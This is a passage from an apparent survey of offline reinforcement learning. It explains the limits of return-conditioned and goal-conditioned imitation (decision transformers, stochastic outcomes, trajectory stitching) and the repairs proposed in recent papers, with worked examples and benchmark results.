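Tanaka and colleagues report that their design reduced the average gap between requested and obtained returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. Yang and Zhang measured a much smaller improvement of about 13%, with the average error falling from 21.4 to 18.6. They tested at least 32 targets per dataset, while Tanaka and colleagues tested seven. Much of the difference comes from HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, where the new design raised the error from 30.9 to 50.2. On the other eight datasets, the average error fell by a little under 30%. The extra attention therefore helps in most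 cases but does not ensure that the network uses the return correctly.

Another approach is to remove returns that the model doesn't need. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that successive returns-to-go differ by exactly one reward, so the full sequence of returns contains only the latest target and the rewards already received. If past observations and actions provide everything relevant about the current state, those rewards add nothing. Their transformer therefore receives only observations and actions, and the model uses the latest target to scale and shift the transformer's output just before predicting the action.

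This raised the score on Hopper's medium dataset from 68.3 to 99.4, but the score on HalfCheetah's medium dataset rose only from 42.5 to 43.0. Hiding the old return tokens from an ordinary decision transformer changed scores by less than two points on every dataset, so the gain must come mainly from the new way of applying the target or from the combination of both changes.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, from much the same team, generalizes the idea in a model called SlimDT. It can combine the returns with the states before the transformer processes them, or with the transformer's output. Either way, the sequence is a third shorter, which in theory reduces the computation needed to run the transformer to 4/9 of what it was. On D4RL's Adroit tasks, in which a robotic hand uses tools and opens doors, the average score rose from 32.2 to 53.1. The 53.1 average uses the best of eight designs for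 each task, and the best single design averaged 48.3.

The Adroit results also qualify the redundancy argument. Rewards in these tasks can change abruptly after a small movement, and designs that used the whole history of returns worked better than those that used only the current return. Past rewards apparently helped the network detect events that were hard to identify from the states. Both papers report only scores, so they don't show whether the obtained return followed the requested return any more closely.

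### Training actions to follow the order of requests

Yang and Zhang change the training objective as well. Their model, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a learned value function Q to judge actions. The requirement is that a higher target R should never lead to an action with a lower value:

∂Q(s, π(s, R)) / ∂R ≥ 0.

Computing this derivative directly is slow, so training compares two requests instead. It adds a random amount δ to the returns in the input and obtains a second action, a_δ, alongside the original action a. If δ is positive, a_δ should have at least as high a value as a. If δ is negative, its value should be no higher. The alignment loss is

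L_align = |Q(s, a_δ) − Q(s, a)| when the order is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

The total loss is the usual imitation loss plus λ times the alignment loss, L_align. The alignment loss enforces only the order of returns, so a policy that scored 10 when asked for 50 and 20 when asked for 100 would satisfy it perfectly. The imitation loss has to supply the scale by linking particular returns to recorded actions.

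For HalfCheetah, the random change δ has a standard deviation of 15,000 points, more than the difference between random and expert performance. The network is therefore trained on requested returns far outside the data, unlike an ordinary decision transformer. When Yang and Zhang reduced the standard deviation to 500 points on the medium dataset, the highest score was only 43.3, compared with 65.5 at the usual setting.

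Q-ALIGN DT reduced the average alignment error from 21.4 to 9.0. The alignment loss alone reduced it to 12.8, and a small convolution layer, which mixes information from neighboring time steps, reduced it to 19.3 on its own. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, the full model's error was only 1.2. On the medium dataset it was 12.4, but the highest score there was about 65. A policy that achieved every requested return up to 65, and scored 65 when asked for more, would have an error of about 12, so most of the remaining error may be due to a ceiling on performance.

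The value function has to improve along with the policy. Yang and Zhang train it on the actions the policy would choose if given a somewhat higher target, so that its estimates reflect good behavior. When they fixed the value function after initial training, the average error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase was at low targets, which can thus be harder to meet than high ones. Robots given low targets collapsed within the first few steps and obtained almost nothing. Yang and Zhang suggest that many different behaviors produce low returns and that the fixed value function could hardly tell them apart.

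The method also depends on how well values predict returns. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94 on Hopper's medium dataset. It was 0.26 on an Ant maze task with a reward only at the goal, where the method scored below CQL.

Pei and colleagues use a value function only when the policy acts. Their system, Doctor, samples N targets close to the requested return g, generates an action for each, and executes the one whose estimated value is closest to g. For a single decision, they prove that the gap between g and the chosen action's true value is at most

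ρ + 2ε,

where ρ is the gap for the best candidate and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. More candidates can reduce ρ but not ε. If g is higher than every estimate, the rule picks the candidate with the highest one, which is a sensible response to an excessive request. Without this selection step, the average gap between requested and obtained returns rose from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker2d's medium dataset and from 10.4 to 12.9 on Hopper's.

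Low targets remained difficult in at least one example, a small maze where requests for 10, 40 and 80 points produced scores of about 38, 47 and 80. The value estimates favor good continuations of an episode, so they may be a poor guide to how an agent can score only 10.

### Why value gradients can weaken control

Other researchers had already combined decision transformers with value functions, mainly to raise scores. One such model, QT, minimizes

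‖π(s, R) − a‖² − η Q(s, π(s, R)).

The first term trains the policy to imitate the recorded action a, which depends on the return R. The second pushes the policy toward actions with higher values, and η sets its strength. Because the action that maximizes Q in a given state is the same for every R, the second term pulls the policy toward that action whatever return is requested. A larger η therefore makes the policy less responsive to the request. QCS, another model in Yang and Zhang's comparison, also trains its policy with value gradients.

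| Model | Average score | Average alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT's error on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset was 63.7. A policy that scored about 107 whatever return was requested would have nearly the same error. Such a policy would work very well for a user who always wants the maximum return, but it could not provide an opponent of moderate skill.

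Q-ALIGN DT also uses values, but its extra loss falls to zero once two actions are in the right order. Yang and Zhang tried a version that kept widening the gap between the actions, and its score on Walker2d's medium dataset fell from 95.1 to 14.3. They prove that, with a fixed value function and data that cover every action, their ideal policy approaches the highest-valued action as the target grows without limit, as QT's does. At lower targets, the policy can still choose other actions.

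### Running at a requested speed

Yang and Zhang then used the target return to control the robot's speed rather than its score. HalfCheetah's ordinary reward depends mainly on speed, so a policy that follows its target return should also run faster or slower as the target changes. In HalfCheetah-Vel, the robot has to match a given speed v* between 0 and 3. At each step it loses |v − v*| points plus a small penalty for its movements, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The models had trained only on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. They had no input for the desired speed, so the target return was the only way to specify it.

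The right target was not obvious, because the cost of movement depends on how the robot runs. Yang and Zhang therefore tried 40 targets for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, and kept the best for each. They interpolated linearly between these two to set the targets for all other speeds. They call this zero-shot transfer because the network's weights did not change, but it required trials in the new task. With only five targets per speed tried instead of 40, Q-ALIGN DT's average return fell from −142 to −159.

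| Model | Training data | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT, shown five steps by an expert | HalfCheetah-Vel | −39 |
| MACAW | HalfCheetah-Vel | −122 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Ordinary HalfCheetah | −142 |
| Prompt-DT, no expert steps | HalfCheetah-Vel | −188 |
| Return-aligned decision transformer | Ordinary HalfCheetah | −755 |
| Decision transformer | Ordinary HalfCheetah | −765 |
| QT | Ordinary HalfCheetah | −825 |

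If the desired speeds are spread evenly, a robot that stood still would average about −300. The decision transformer scored much lower even with the best of 40 targets at each end, so it must have been running far too fast. Q-ALIGN DT clearly could slow down, but its average alone does not show that it tracked the desired speeds precisely, because a robot that always ran at a speed of 1.5 would average about −150 before movement penalties.

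A second test used speeds from 4 to 10 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Q-ALIGN DT had the best average, although the return-aligned model beat it at speeds of 6, 7 and 8. For desired speeds of 8, 9 and 10, the ordinary decision transformer lost about 4,100, 3,250 and 2,400 points. A robot running at a steady 12, close to the expert's speed, would lose roughly the same amounts.

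## When asking for a high return selects a lucky action

A recorded return depends on both luck and the agent's actions. If an agent takes a foolish bet and wins, outcome-conditioned imitation treats the bet as a correct example of how to obtain the winnings. This problem cannot appear in D4RL's running-robot tasks, because in the simulator the same action in the same state always has the same result.

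### What return conditioning learns from unlimited data

Suppose that the data are unlimited and that the network fits them perfectly. Let β(a | s) be the behavior policy, the policy that produced the data. Let P(R | s, a) be the probability that a return of R followed when it took action a in state s. When asked for R, the trained policy chooses a with probability P(a | s, R), which is the behavior function of upside-down reinforcement learning without the time limit. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) rewrite this probability with Bayes' rule:

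π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The policy starts from the behavior policy and gives more weight to actions that led to R more often than average. The formula doesn't include an action's average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a request for a high return therefore favors actions with a good chance of an extreme result, which are not necessarily the actions with the highest average return.

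### Two gambles

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice that depends on a small number ε. With ε = 0.1, a safe action always pays 0.9, while a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The behavior policy chooses each half the time. For a request of 1, the formula gives

π(safe | 1) = 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0,

π(risky | 1) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

The safe action never yields a return of exactly 1, so a policy conditioned on that return always gambles and averages 0.1 instead of 0.9. More data cannot help, because the formula is already for unlimited data. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know to request it.

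In another of their examples, no request works. Both actions pay either 1 or 0, and the behavior policy rarely chooses the better one.

| | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of paying 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of the data with this action and a return of 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of the data with this action and a return of 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Among the runs that returned 1, half used the better action and half used the worse one, so a policy asked for a return of 1 picks each action half the time. It averages 0.5, while always taking the better action would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, leads to the worse action almost every time.

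Requesting a return of 1 still improves on the behavior policy, which averages only 0.18. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* explains why the two gambles differ. When the safe action returns 0.9, that return counts as a failure under a request for 1, so the criterion for success conflicts with the aim of a high average. If every return is 0 or 1, the criterion matches the aim, and imitating the successful runs improves the policy, though conservatively.

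### When a requested return is achievable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the request. Episodes last H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the theorem has three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every initial state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism:** at every step, the reward and next state differ from a fixed prediction with probability at most ε.
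- **Consistent targets:** the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a decision transformer.

Then

requested return − average obtained return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

One factor of H is the number of steps at which a surprise can occur, and the other is the largest loss of return that one surprise can cause. The term 1/α appears because a surprise with probability ε at each step can be up to 1/α times as common among the runs that achieved the requested return. The policy imitates those runs, but surprises occur at the ordinary rate when it acts.

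In the choice between a guaranteed return of 0.9 and a small chance of 1, α is 0.05 when the requested return is 1. The bound on the shortfall is then 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use such examples to show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

If ε is zero, the bound is also zero, and the policy achieves any return that the data cover. Asking for the best achievable return then produces an optimal policy, but the data must contain that return and the user must know what it is. Temporal-difference methods require neither, though they make assumptions about how well the network can represent values.

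### Rare returns in a world without luck

Return coverage can be a severe problem even in a deterministic environment. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two paths. On the good path, one action earns 1 point per step, but the behavior policy continues with it only 10% of the time. On the poor path, the corresponding action earns half a point, and the behavior policy continues with it 50% of the time. A total of k points therefore requires k such choices on the good path and 2k on the poor one, with probabilities proportional to

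0.1ᵏ on the good path and 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ on the poor path.

When asked for 5 points, the policy favors the poor path by almost 100 to 1. It favors the good path only when asked for more than H/2 points, the most that the poor path can yield. A return that high occurs with probability at most 10^(−H/2), so with 20 steps the data would need about ten billion episodes to contain one example. A temporal-difference method can learn that the good path yields twice as much from single steps, which are plentiful in the data.

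To test the same difficulty with neural networks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane with a goal region in the center. The data came from a random walk that drifted toward the top right. They kept the movements the same and changed only the reward:

| Reward | Result for return-conditioned policies |
|---|---|
| 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it | Never learned to obtain a positive return |
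| 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere | Poor, though the returns at least showed which runs had reached the goal |
| 1 in the goal region, falling gradually with distance | Good, but below IQL, a temporal-difference method |

With the ring, a random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the penalty zone than in the goal, so even successful runs had low returns.

They found a similar pattern on D4RL. In mazes for a four-legged robot, where the behavior policy was highly random, temporal-difference methods did far better than return-conditioned ones. The dynamics of these tasks are deterministic, so luck cannot explain the gap. When a robotic hand had to learn to turn a pen from only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations, the decision transformer outperformed the temporal-difference methods. With 5,000 expert recordings of the same task, the temporal-difference methods recovered.

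### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Even a request for exactly what the best action pays can fail. In a gamble by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, each of three actions makes up a third of the data. One action always pays 1. Another also pays 1 half the time, but loses 2.5 on average, and the last is a losing bet that never pays exactly 1. A policy asked for 1 takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and the bet that sometimes pays 1 the rest of the time. Its average return is

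(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

The trouble is that the policy learns only from the runs in which the bet paid off. In those runs, the agent always wins, which is not how the environment works. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way can reliably achieve an outcome z only if

P(next state | history, z) = P(next state | history),

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, knowledge of the outcome must not help to predict what the environment does next. "The agent won the bet" fails this test, while "the agent took the bet" passes it.

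Their method, ESPER, finds outcomes that pass the test in three steps:

1. A network sorts the recorded runs into groups. Its training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes groups that help a second network to predict the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A decision transformer trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

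A lucky win and an unlucky loss from the same bet then have the same label. The user asks for an average return rather than a particular result. Paster and colleagues compared the best scores of three methods trained on recorded data. The highest possible average on each task was 1. In Connect Four, the opponent randomly failed to play in the rightmost column some of the time. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent had to create a tile worth 128.

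| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For the decision transformer in Connect Four, the paper's text gives a maximum of only 0.2, but its table gives 0.80. ESPER does better than either figure. ESPER's returns also followed the requested returns more closely, and in 2048 a user could set its win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. On one task, the decision transformer did no better with the full five million steps of data than with 5% of them. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and the competition between its networks can make training sensitive to the settings.

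Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, so a policy that receives only this average may mix them. They also point out that ESPER does not account for randomness in the rewards. Their policy instead receives a learned code z that summarizes the future of a run, subject to two constraints:

I(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; z | history, action) = 0.

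The code can therefore contain information about the agent's later choices but not about its luck. A separate network V(z) estimates the average return for each code. Before an episode, the system samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals V(z) if the constraints hold exactly, the data reflect the real environment, and the networks make no errors. In practice, training only approximates the constraints. They tested the method with 1,000 samples on the gamble for which no target return works. It came close to the best possible average because it distinguished the two actions by their average payment, while return conditioning still favored neither action.

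The methods were also compared on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways. They all did about equally well on data from a fairly good policy. When the data were poor, the decision transformer had little advantage over plain imitation, while dichotomy of control still learned reasonable behavior. Labels based on an action's advantage, which some robot policies use, offer another way to avoid selecting lucky actions.

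### Retraining on lucky outcomes

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* proves that an upside-down agent often cannot correct these mistakes by practice, even though it collects new data with its latest policy. The proof uses commands to reach a particular state. In the paper's example, an agent has one step to either stay where it is or move to another state. Each action has its intended result with probability 0.6 and the opposite result otherwise. The best policy chooses the action meant to reach the commanded state, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

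Suppose that training starts from this optimal policy and that both commands are equally common. The algorithm labels each run with the place the agent actually reached. Among the runs that ended in the other place, 60% began with "move" and 40% began with "stay" and a slip. The new policy copies these proportions, so its success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Training has made an optimal policy worse, and further rounds don't change it. "Diverge" in the title therefore means only that the policy moves away from the optimum. In each round, the algorithm multiplies the frequency of each action by its chance of reaching the goal. If it repeated this for a single command, the policy would gradually favor the better action. But the algorithm pools the runs from both commands, and each action makes up half of the pooled runs, so every round starts again from equal frequencies.

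The paper proves more generally that the algorithm cannot converge to an optimal policy if, at the last step before the deadline, two goals have different best actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, examine how much randomness is tolerable. In a deterministic environment, one round of training produces an optimal policy if the initial policy tries every action. They prove that the probability of reaching the goal changes continuously as a little randomness is added to such an environment, so performance stays close to optimal if the randomness is small enough. In the example with two places, if each action works 99% of the time, the trained policy succeeds about 98% of the time.

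In some environments that are already random, by contrast, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a large jump in performance. The continuity result for deterministic environments holds after any finite number of training rounds. Štrupl and colleagues prove it for unlimited training only in two special cases, one of which is when the optimal policy is unique, and for a modified algorithm that always takes some actions at random. All of their results assume a finite environment, unlimited samples and a policy stored exactly.

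### How much determinism is enough

Štrupl and colleagues note that people kept using upside-down methods outside deterministic environments partly because many environments have only minor randomness. Srivastava and colleagues' results on simulated control tasks support this defense, and so does the continuity theorem. But the bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues depends on α and H as well as on ε. Consider an episode of 1,000 steps and a return that occurs in 10% of the data. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 100 points out of a possible 1,000, ε must satisfy

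ε × (10 + 2) × 1,000² ≤ 100,

which allows about one surprise in 120,000 steps. Few physical systems are that predictable. However, this is a worst case in which one surprise can ruin the whole episode, and a robot that recovers from a slip would lose far less. When Yang and colleagues added noise to the actions of simulated robots, their method generally did better than the decision transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as a humanoid.

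A small ε also does not help if only luck can produce the requested return. With ε = 0.01, the safe action returns 0.99 and the risky one returns 1 with probability 0.01. The environment is now more predictable, but a policy asked for a return of 1 still takes the risky action every time, and its average return is 0.01, down from 0.1. This happens because α shrinks in proportion to ε, so ε/α stays at 2.

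The continuity theorem is consistent with this result because it concerns the probability of fulfilling the exact command. By that measure, the gamble is the correct response to a request for 1, since no other action gives a return of 1. The defense therefore works for returns that the agent could obtain without luck, but not for a user who asks for the highest score on record but wants a high average. The defense is weaker still outside simulators. Paster and colleagues mention conversation, driving and navigation in unfamiliar places, where hidden information has the same effect as chance.

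### Repairs with guarantees

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of consistent targets. At every step, the method requests the highest return in the data from the current state, regardless of how much reward the agent has already collected. If a good continuation from that state appears in another recording, the agent can switch to it. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as a policy conditioned on any consistent target. With limited data, their guarantee requires the highest return from each state to occur with at least some minimum probability. The data must also cover the states that the new policy visits.

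However, the theorem needs a further condition. If one action always returns 0.9 and another has a small chance of returning 1, the highest recorded return is 1, so this method would always choose the risky action. Requesting a return of 0.9 would select the safe one. Liu and colleagues use fixed rewards, but the same problem arises if the risky action leads by chance to a state with a reward of 1. Their analysis of stochastic environments shows that the method approaches its ideal policy as data accumulate, but that policy may still choose the risky action.

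Their experiments mostly concern deterministic tasks, where the method does help. On nine D4RL robot datasets, RvS, the simple network from Emmons and colleagues, scored a total of 524 with the best of three fixed rules for choosing the target. The new method scored 602 without any search for a target. In medium-sized mazes for the four-legged robot, both methods scored below 1 out of 100.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the trained policy fixed and adjust the two targets it receives, one for reward and one for safety cost, such as a limit on dangerous events. In earlier models of this kind, the actual cost was above the target in some tasks and far below it in others. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the gap between target and actual returns is approximately a smooth random function of the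 target plus a small bias. A few trials can therefore help predict the results of nearby targets. The system searches for the targets that yield the highest reward, trying only those it predicts to be safe with high probability.

This proof again assumes near-determinism and return coverage, although it allows small variations in reward, which would be surprises under the earlier theorem. The method also requires trials in the real environment. These could show that requesting 0.9 works better than requesting 1, but they cannot help when both actions yield only 0 or 1 and every available target gives a poor policy.

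## Reaching new goals, and familiar goals from new starting points

Some policies take a goal state as their specification, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of blocks. The simplest way to train one is goal-conditioned supervised learning, which Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019). It is outcome-conditioned imitation in which the goal g for each recorded step is a state the agent reached later in the same trajectory. The agent can then pursue goals with the new policy, add the resulting trajectories to its data and repeat. Many researchers instead train once on fixed recordings, which is often called goal-conditioned behavioral cloning.

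A request can be new because the goal lies outside the data, or because no trajectory in the data connects a familiar starting point to a familiar goal. Someone who knows the way from the airport to the taxi stand, and has taken taxis from there to a museum, can get from the airport to the museum without having made the whole trip before. Reinforcement learning researchers call this stitching, because the solution joins parts of several trajectories.

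Researchers also use "stitching" to mean finding good routes that are rare in the data, or improving on the behavior policy over several rounds. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it as combinatorial generalization, or success on combinations of states and goals that appeared only separately in training. More data would eventually include examples of a rare route, but not a state-goal pair that the behavior policies never produce.

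### A pair that never occurs

The example has five states and two actions, up and right. One policy collects half the data by going up from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. Another collects the other half by going right from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. States 4 and 5 are dead ends. Hindsight relabeling turns these two trajectories into the following training examples.

| State | Goal | Recorded action |
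|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 or 5 | up |
| 3 | 5 | up |
| 1 | 3 or 4 | right |
| 3 | 4 | right |

To get from state 2 to state 4, an agent should go up to state 3 and then right. The data contain both actions, but no example pairs state 2 with goal 4. The only policy that visits state 2 always ends in state 5, so collecting more trajectories from the same policies would not add the missing pair.

Ghugare and colleagues compare the data with an averaged policy, which in each state copies the recorded actions in proportion to their frequency. It visits every state as often as the two original policies do together. In state 3, however, it goes up half the time and right half the time, wherever it came from. With a discount factor γ, the weight of state 4 among the futures of state 2 is

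(1 − γ)(½γ² + ½γ³ + ½γ⁴ + …) = γ²/2,

while in the training data it is 0. The measure of combinatorial generalization is the difference between a policy's success on start-goal pairs from the averaged policy and its success on pairs from the recorded trajectories.

Ordinary guarantees for supervised learning apply only to new examples from the training distribution, where a model with low error on enough training examples will also have low error. The pair (2, 4) has probability zero in that distribution, so a policy can do anything there without raising its expected error. For example, two rules can fit the table perfectly and still choose different actions for this pair. The first goes up from state 2, goes right from state 1, and uses the goal only in state 3, so it chooses correctly for the new pair. The second goes right whenever the goal is 4, goes up whenever it is 5, and uses the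 state only when the goal is 3, so it incorrectly goes right for the new pair.

Temporal-difference learning can fill the gap because it learns from single steps. Kaelbling's table DG(s, a, g), which estimates the number of steps to a goal, shows how. The trajectory from 1 to 4 establishes that DG(3, right, 4) = 1. The step from 2 to 3 belongs to the other trajectory, but the same rule applies to it with goal 4:

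DG(2, up, 4) = 1 + min over a′ of DG(3, a′, 4) = 1 + 1 = 2.

The agent now has a correct estimate for the missing pair. This works only if training applies goal 4 to a step from a trajectory that never reached it. Kaelbling's all-goals updating does this, as does relabeling with goals drawn at random from the whole dataset. Relabeling only with later states of the same trajectory would leave the pair without an estimate.

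Ghugare and colleagues trained decision transformers, with goals in place of returns, in a very similar five-state world. Three of ten training runs solved the new pair, and those models went up from the starting state whatever the goal was. The seven that failed went right whenever they received the test goal. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. In a seven-state world, the same change reduced the number of successful runs from ten to zero. The earlier successes therefore came from policies that ignored the goal in the starting state and happened to take the correct action.

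### Mazes that require stitching

Decision transformers and RvS had done well in the D4RL mazes, which many researchers regarded as a test of stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing already occurred in the training data, whose recordings began and ended in much the same regions as the tests. The recorded agent's direction also depended heavily on its location, so a policy could often choose a good action from its position alone. In the top row of the smallest maze, for instance, the recorded agent always moved right.

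The researchers therefore recorded new data in the same mazes, with a rolling ball and a four-legged robot. Each behavior policy stayed within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. Starts and goals were random within each region, so the recorded trajectories crossed each corridor in both directions. In the tests, the agent had to travel from one region to another.

RvS and the decision transformer both had low success rates on these trips. Increasing the decision transformer's training data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely helped, and adding layers made no difference. This agrees with the five-state example, in which the missing pair stays missing however large the dataset or network is. Success rates were still often above zero, and Ghugare and colleagues suspect that the successes came from lucky regularities like those in the small worlds.

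Their remedy is to add the missing pairs to the training data. Temporal goal augmentation works as follows:

1. Group all recorded states into clusters by distance. The three maze sizes had 20, 40 and 80 clusters.
2. Draw a training example (s, a, g) as usual.
3. Half the time, pick a random state w from the same cluster as g. It may come from another trajectory.
4. Replace g with a state that came after w in w's own trajectory.

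In the five-state example, one trajectory steps up from 2 with goal 3. The other trajectory visits 3 and then reaches 4, so 4 can replace 3 as the goal for that step. The policy then trains on going up from 2 when the goal is 4, which is the example it lacked.

Augmentation improved RvS on five of the six mazes, and success rose by up to 2.5 times over all ten tasks. On the four tasks that used images, augmentation improved RvS every time and the decision transformer three times, although it measured distance only by comparing pixels. One image task tested returns instead of goals. The agent had to collect two keys worth one point each, but it collected only one in each recording, so the requested return of 2 was higher than any in the data. Augmentation can therefore help with some requests above the best recorded return, if the data contains the parts of a solution.

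The method may choose a new goal that is out of reach, because two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together but may be a long walk apart. The combined route may also be a detour, and the policy then learns a poor first step as if it were correct. Each replacement also makes only one join, while a long trip may need several.

*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the goals unchanged and gives the policy an additional input, the probability P of reaching the goal. At test time, the system sets P to the highest value it estimates to be possible. In the paper's version of the crossing example, going up from the start leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and going right never does, so setting P to 1/2 selects the correct action. The paper reports better results than augmentation on Ghugare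 and colleagues' datasets. However, 1/2 is the probability under the averaged policy. The probability model trains on goals from the same trajectory as the starting state, and in those data the probability is 0. The improvement must therefore depend on how the probability model generalizes, which the example does not explain.

### Moving blocks without temporal-difference learning

Monte Carlo methods, like outcome-conditioned imitation, are an alternative to temporal-difference learning. They still learn a value function, or critic, but they train it on what happened in the rest of each episode instead of on the critic's own estimate for the next state. Because each training target comes from a single trajectory, researchers usually expect that these methods cannot stitch.

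Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) question this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They note that real trajectories rarely cross at exactly the same state. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. When trajectories don't cross, even temporal-difference learning can stitch them only if the network gives similar values to similar states, and such a network might stitch them without temporal-difference learning.

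The researchers tested the idea in a grid where an agent can walk, pick up boxes and put them down. Nothing in the grid can trap the agent, and the state space is discrete, so they could say exactly which states were familiar.

| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters (6×6 grid) | Move all boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent one | Move them to the diagonally opposite quarter |
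| Few-to-Many (5×5 grid) | Some boxes start on their targets, and the agent moves the rest | No box starts on its target |

In Quarters, a solution can join two familiar moves at a shared waypoint, as in the five-state example. With one box, DQN with temporal-difference learning was almost perfect on the test. Two Monte Carlo methods, C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), did far worse on the diagonal trip than on the adjacent one. CRL trains its critic to distinguish states that followed an action from random states. With more boxes, only DQN still had meaningful success, and its success rate fell to 0% with four boxes.

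Much of DQN's decline came from a problem that stitching cannot solve. The agent should move every box to an adjacent quarter before moving any box to the final quarter. If it carries one box there too early, the boxes end up in a combination of quarters that never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such tasks open, because a sensible attempt to solve them can lead to unfamiliar states.

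Few-to-Many is closed, meaning that the arrangements of boxes are all familiar and only their combination with the goal is new. The Monte Carlo methods did much better here. With three boxes, and training tasks that required moving two of them, every method except the Monte Carlo version of DQN had a fairly small gap between training and test performance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the exception to poor exploration. CRL also did well with four boxes after training on tasks that required moving only three. A critic that had in effect learned to count misplaced boxes would behave this way, because counting works for four boxes as well as for three.

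The size of the critic mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of learning. The small critic had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the large one had eight layers of 1,024 units in two blocks. The larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test for methods of both kinds, and it helped CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and the temporal-difference version of C-learning most.

These results conflict with those of Ghugare and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Ghugare and colleagues tested policies that imitate actions, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested critics that score actions, so the larger critic's success does not contradict the finding that extra layers failed to help a decision transformer. The Monte Carlo methods also did badly in Quarters, the task closest to the five-state example, even with a single box. The results do conflict on Few-to-Many, which shows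 that a method can solve new combinations without an explicit mechanism for joining trajectories.

Ghugare and colleagues also used fixed datasets in which the tested trips never occurred, whereas each agent in the block tasks collected 500 million steps of its own and kept choosing its actions with considerable randomness. Nothing prevented an agent from picking up a box that was already on its target, so some training episodes may have moved all the boxes. Hindsight relabeling would turn such an episode into an example of the combination that the training tasks excluded. Checking how often that combination occurred in the stored episodes would show how much of the Monte Carlo methods' success came from stitching.

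### Longer trips on OGBench

Most of the recent tests of stitching use OGBench, a collection of recorded datasets for goal-reaching tasks. In its stitching mazes, each recorded trajectory covers at most four cells, but reaching the test goals requires much longer paths. The agent may be a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid, and it may receive coordinates or images.

One approach changes how the network represents states. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder φ to convert both the current state and the goal into vectors, which are the policy's inputs. Besides imitating actions, the network learns to predict a later state's vector φ(s′) from the current state's vector φ(s) and the action taken. The number of steps between the two states is random and occasionally large. States that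 tend to follow one another therefore acquire similar vectors. If a distant goal has nearly the same vector as a waypoint on the path to it, a policy that can reach the waypoint will at least start in the right direction.

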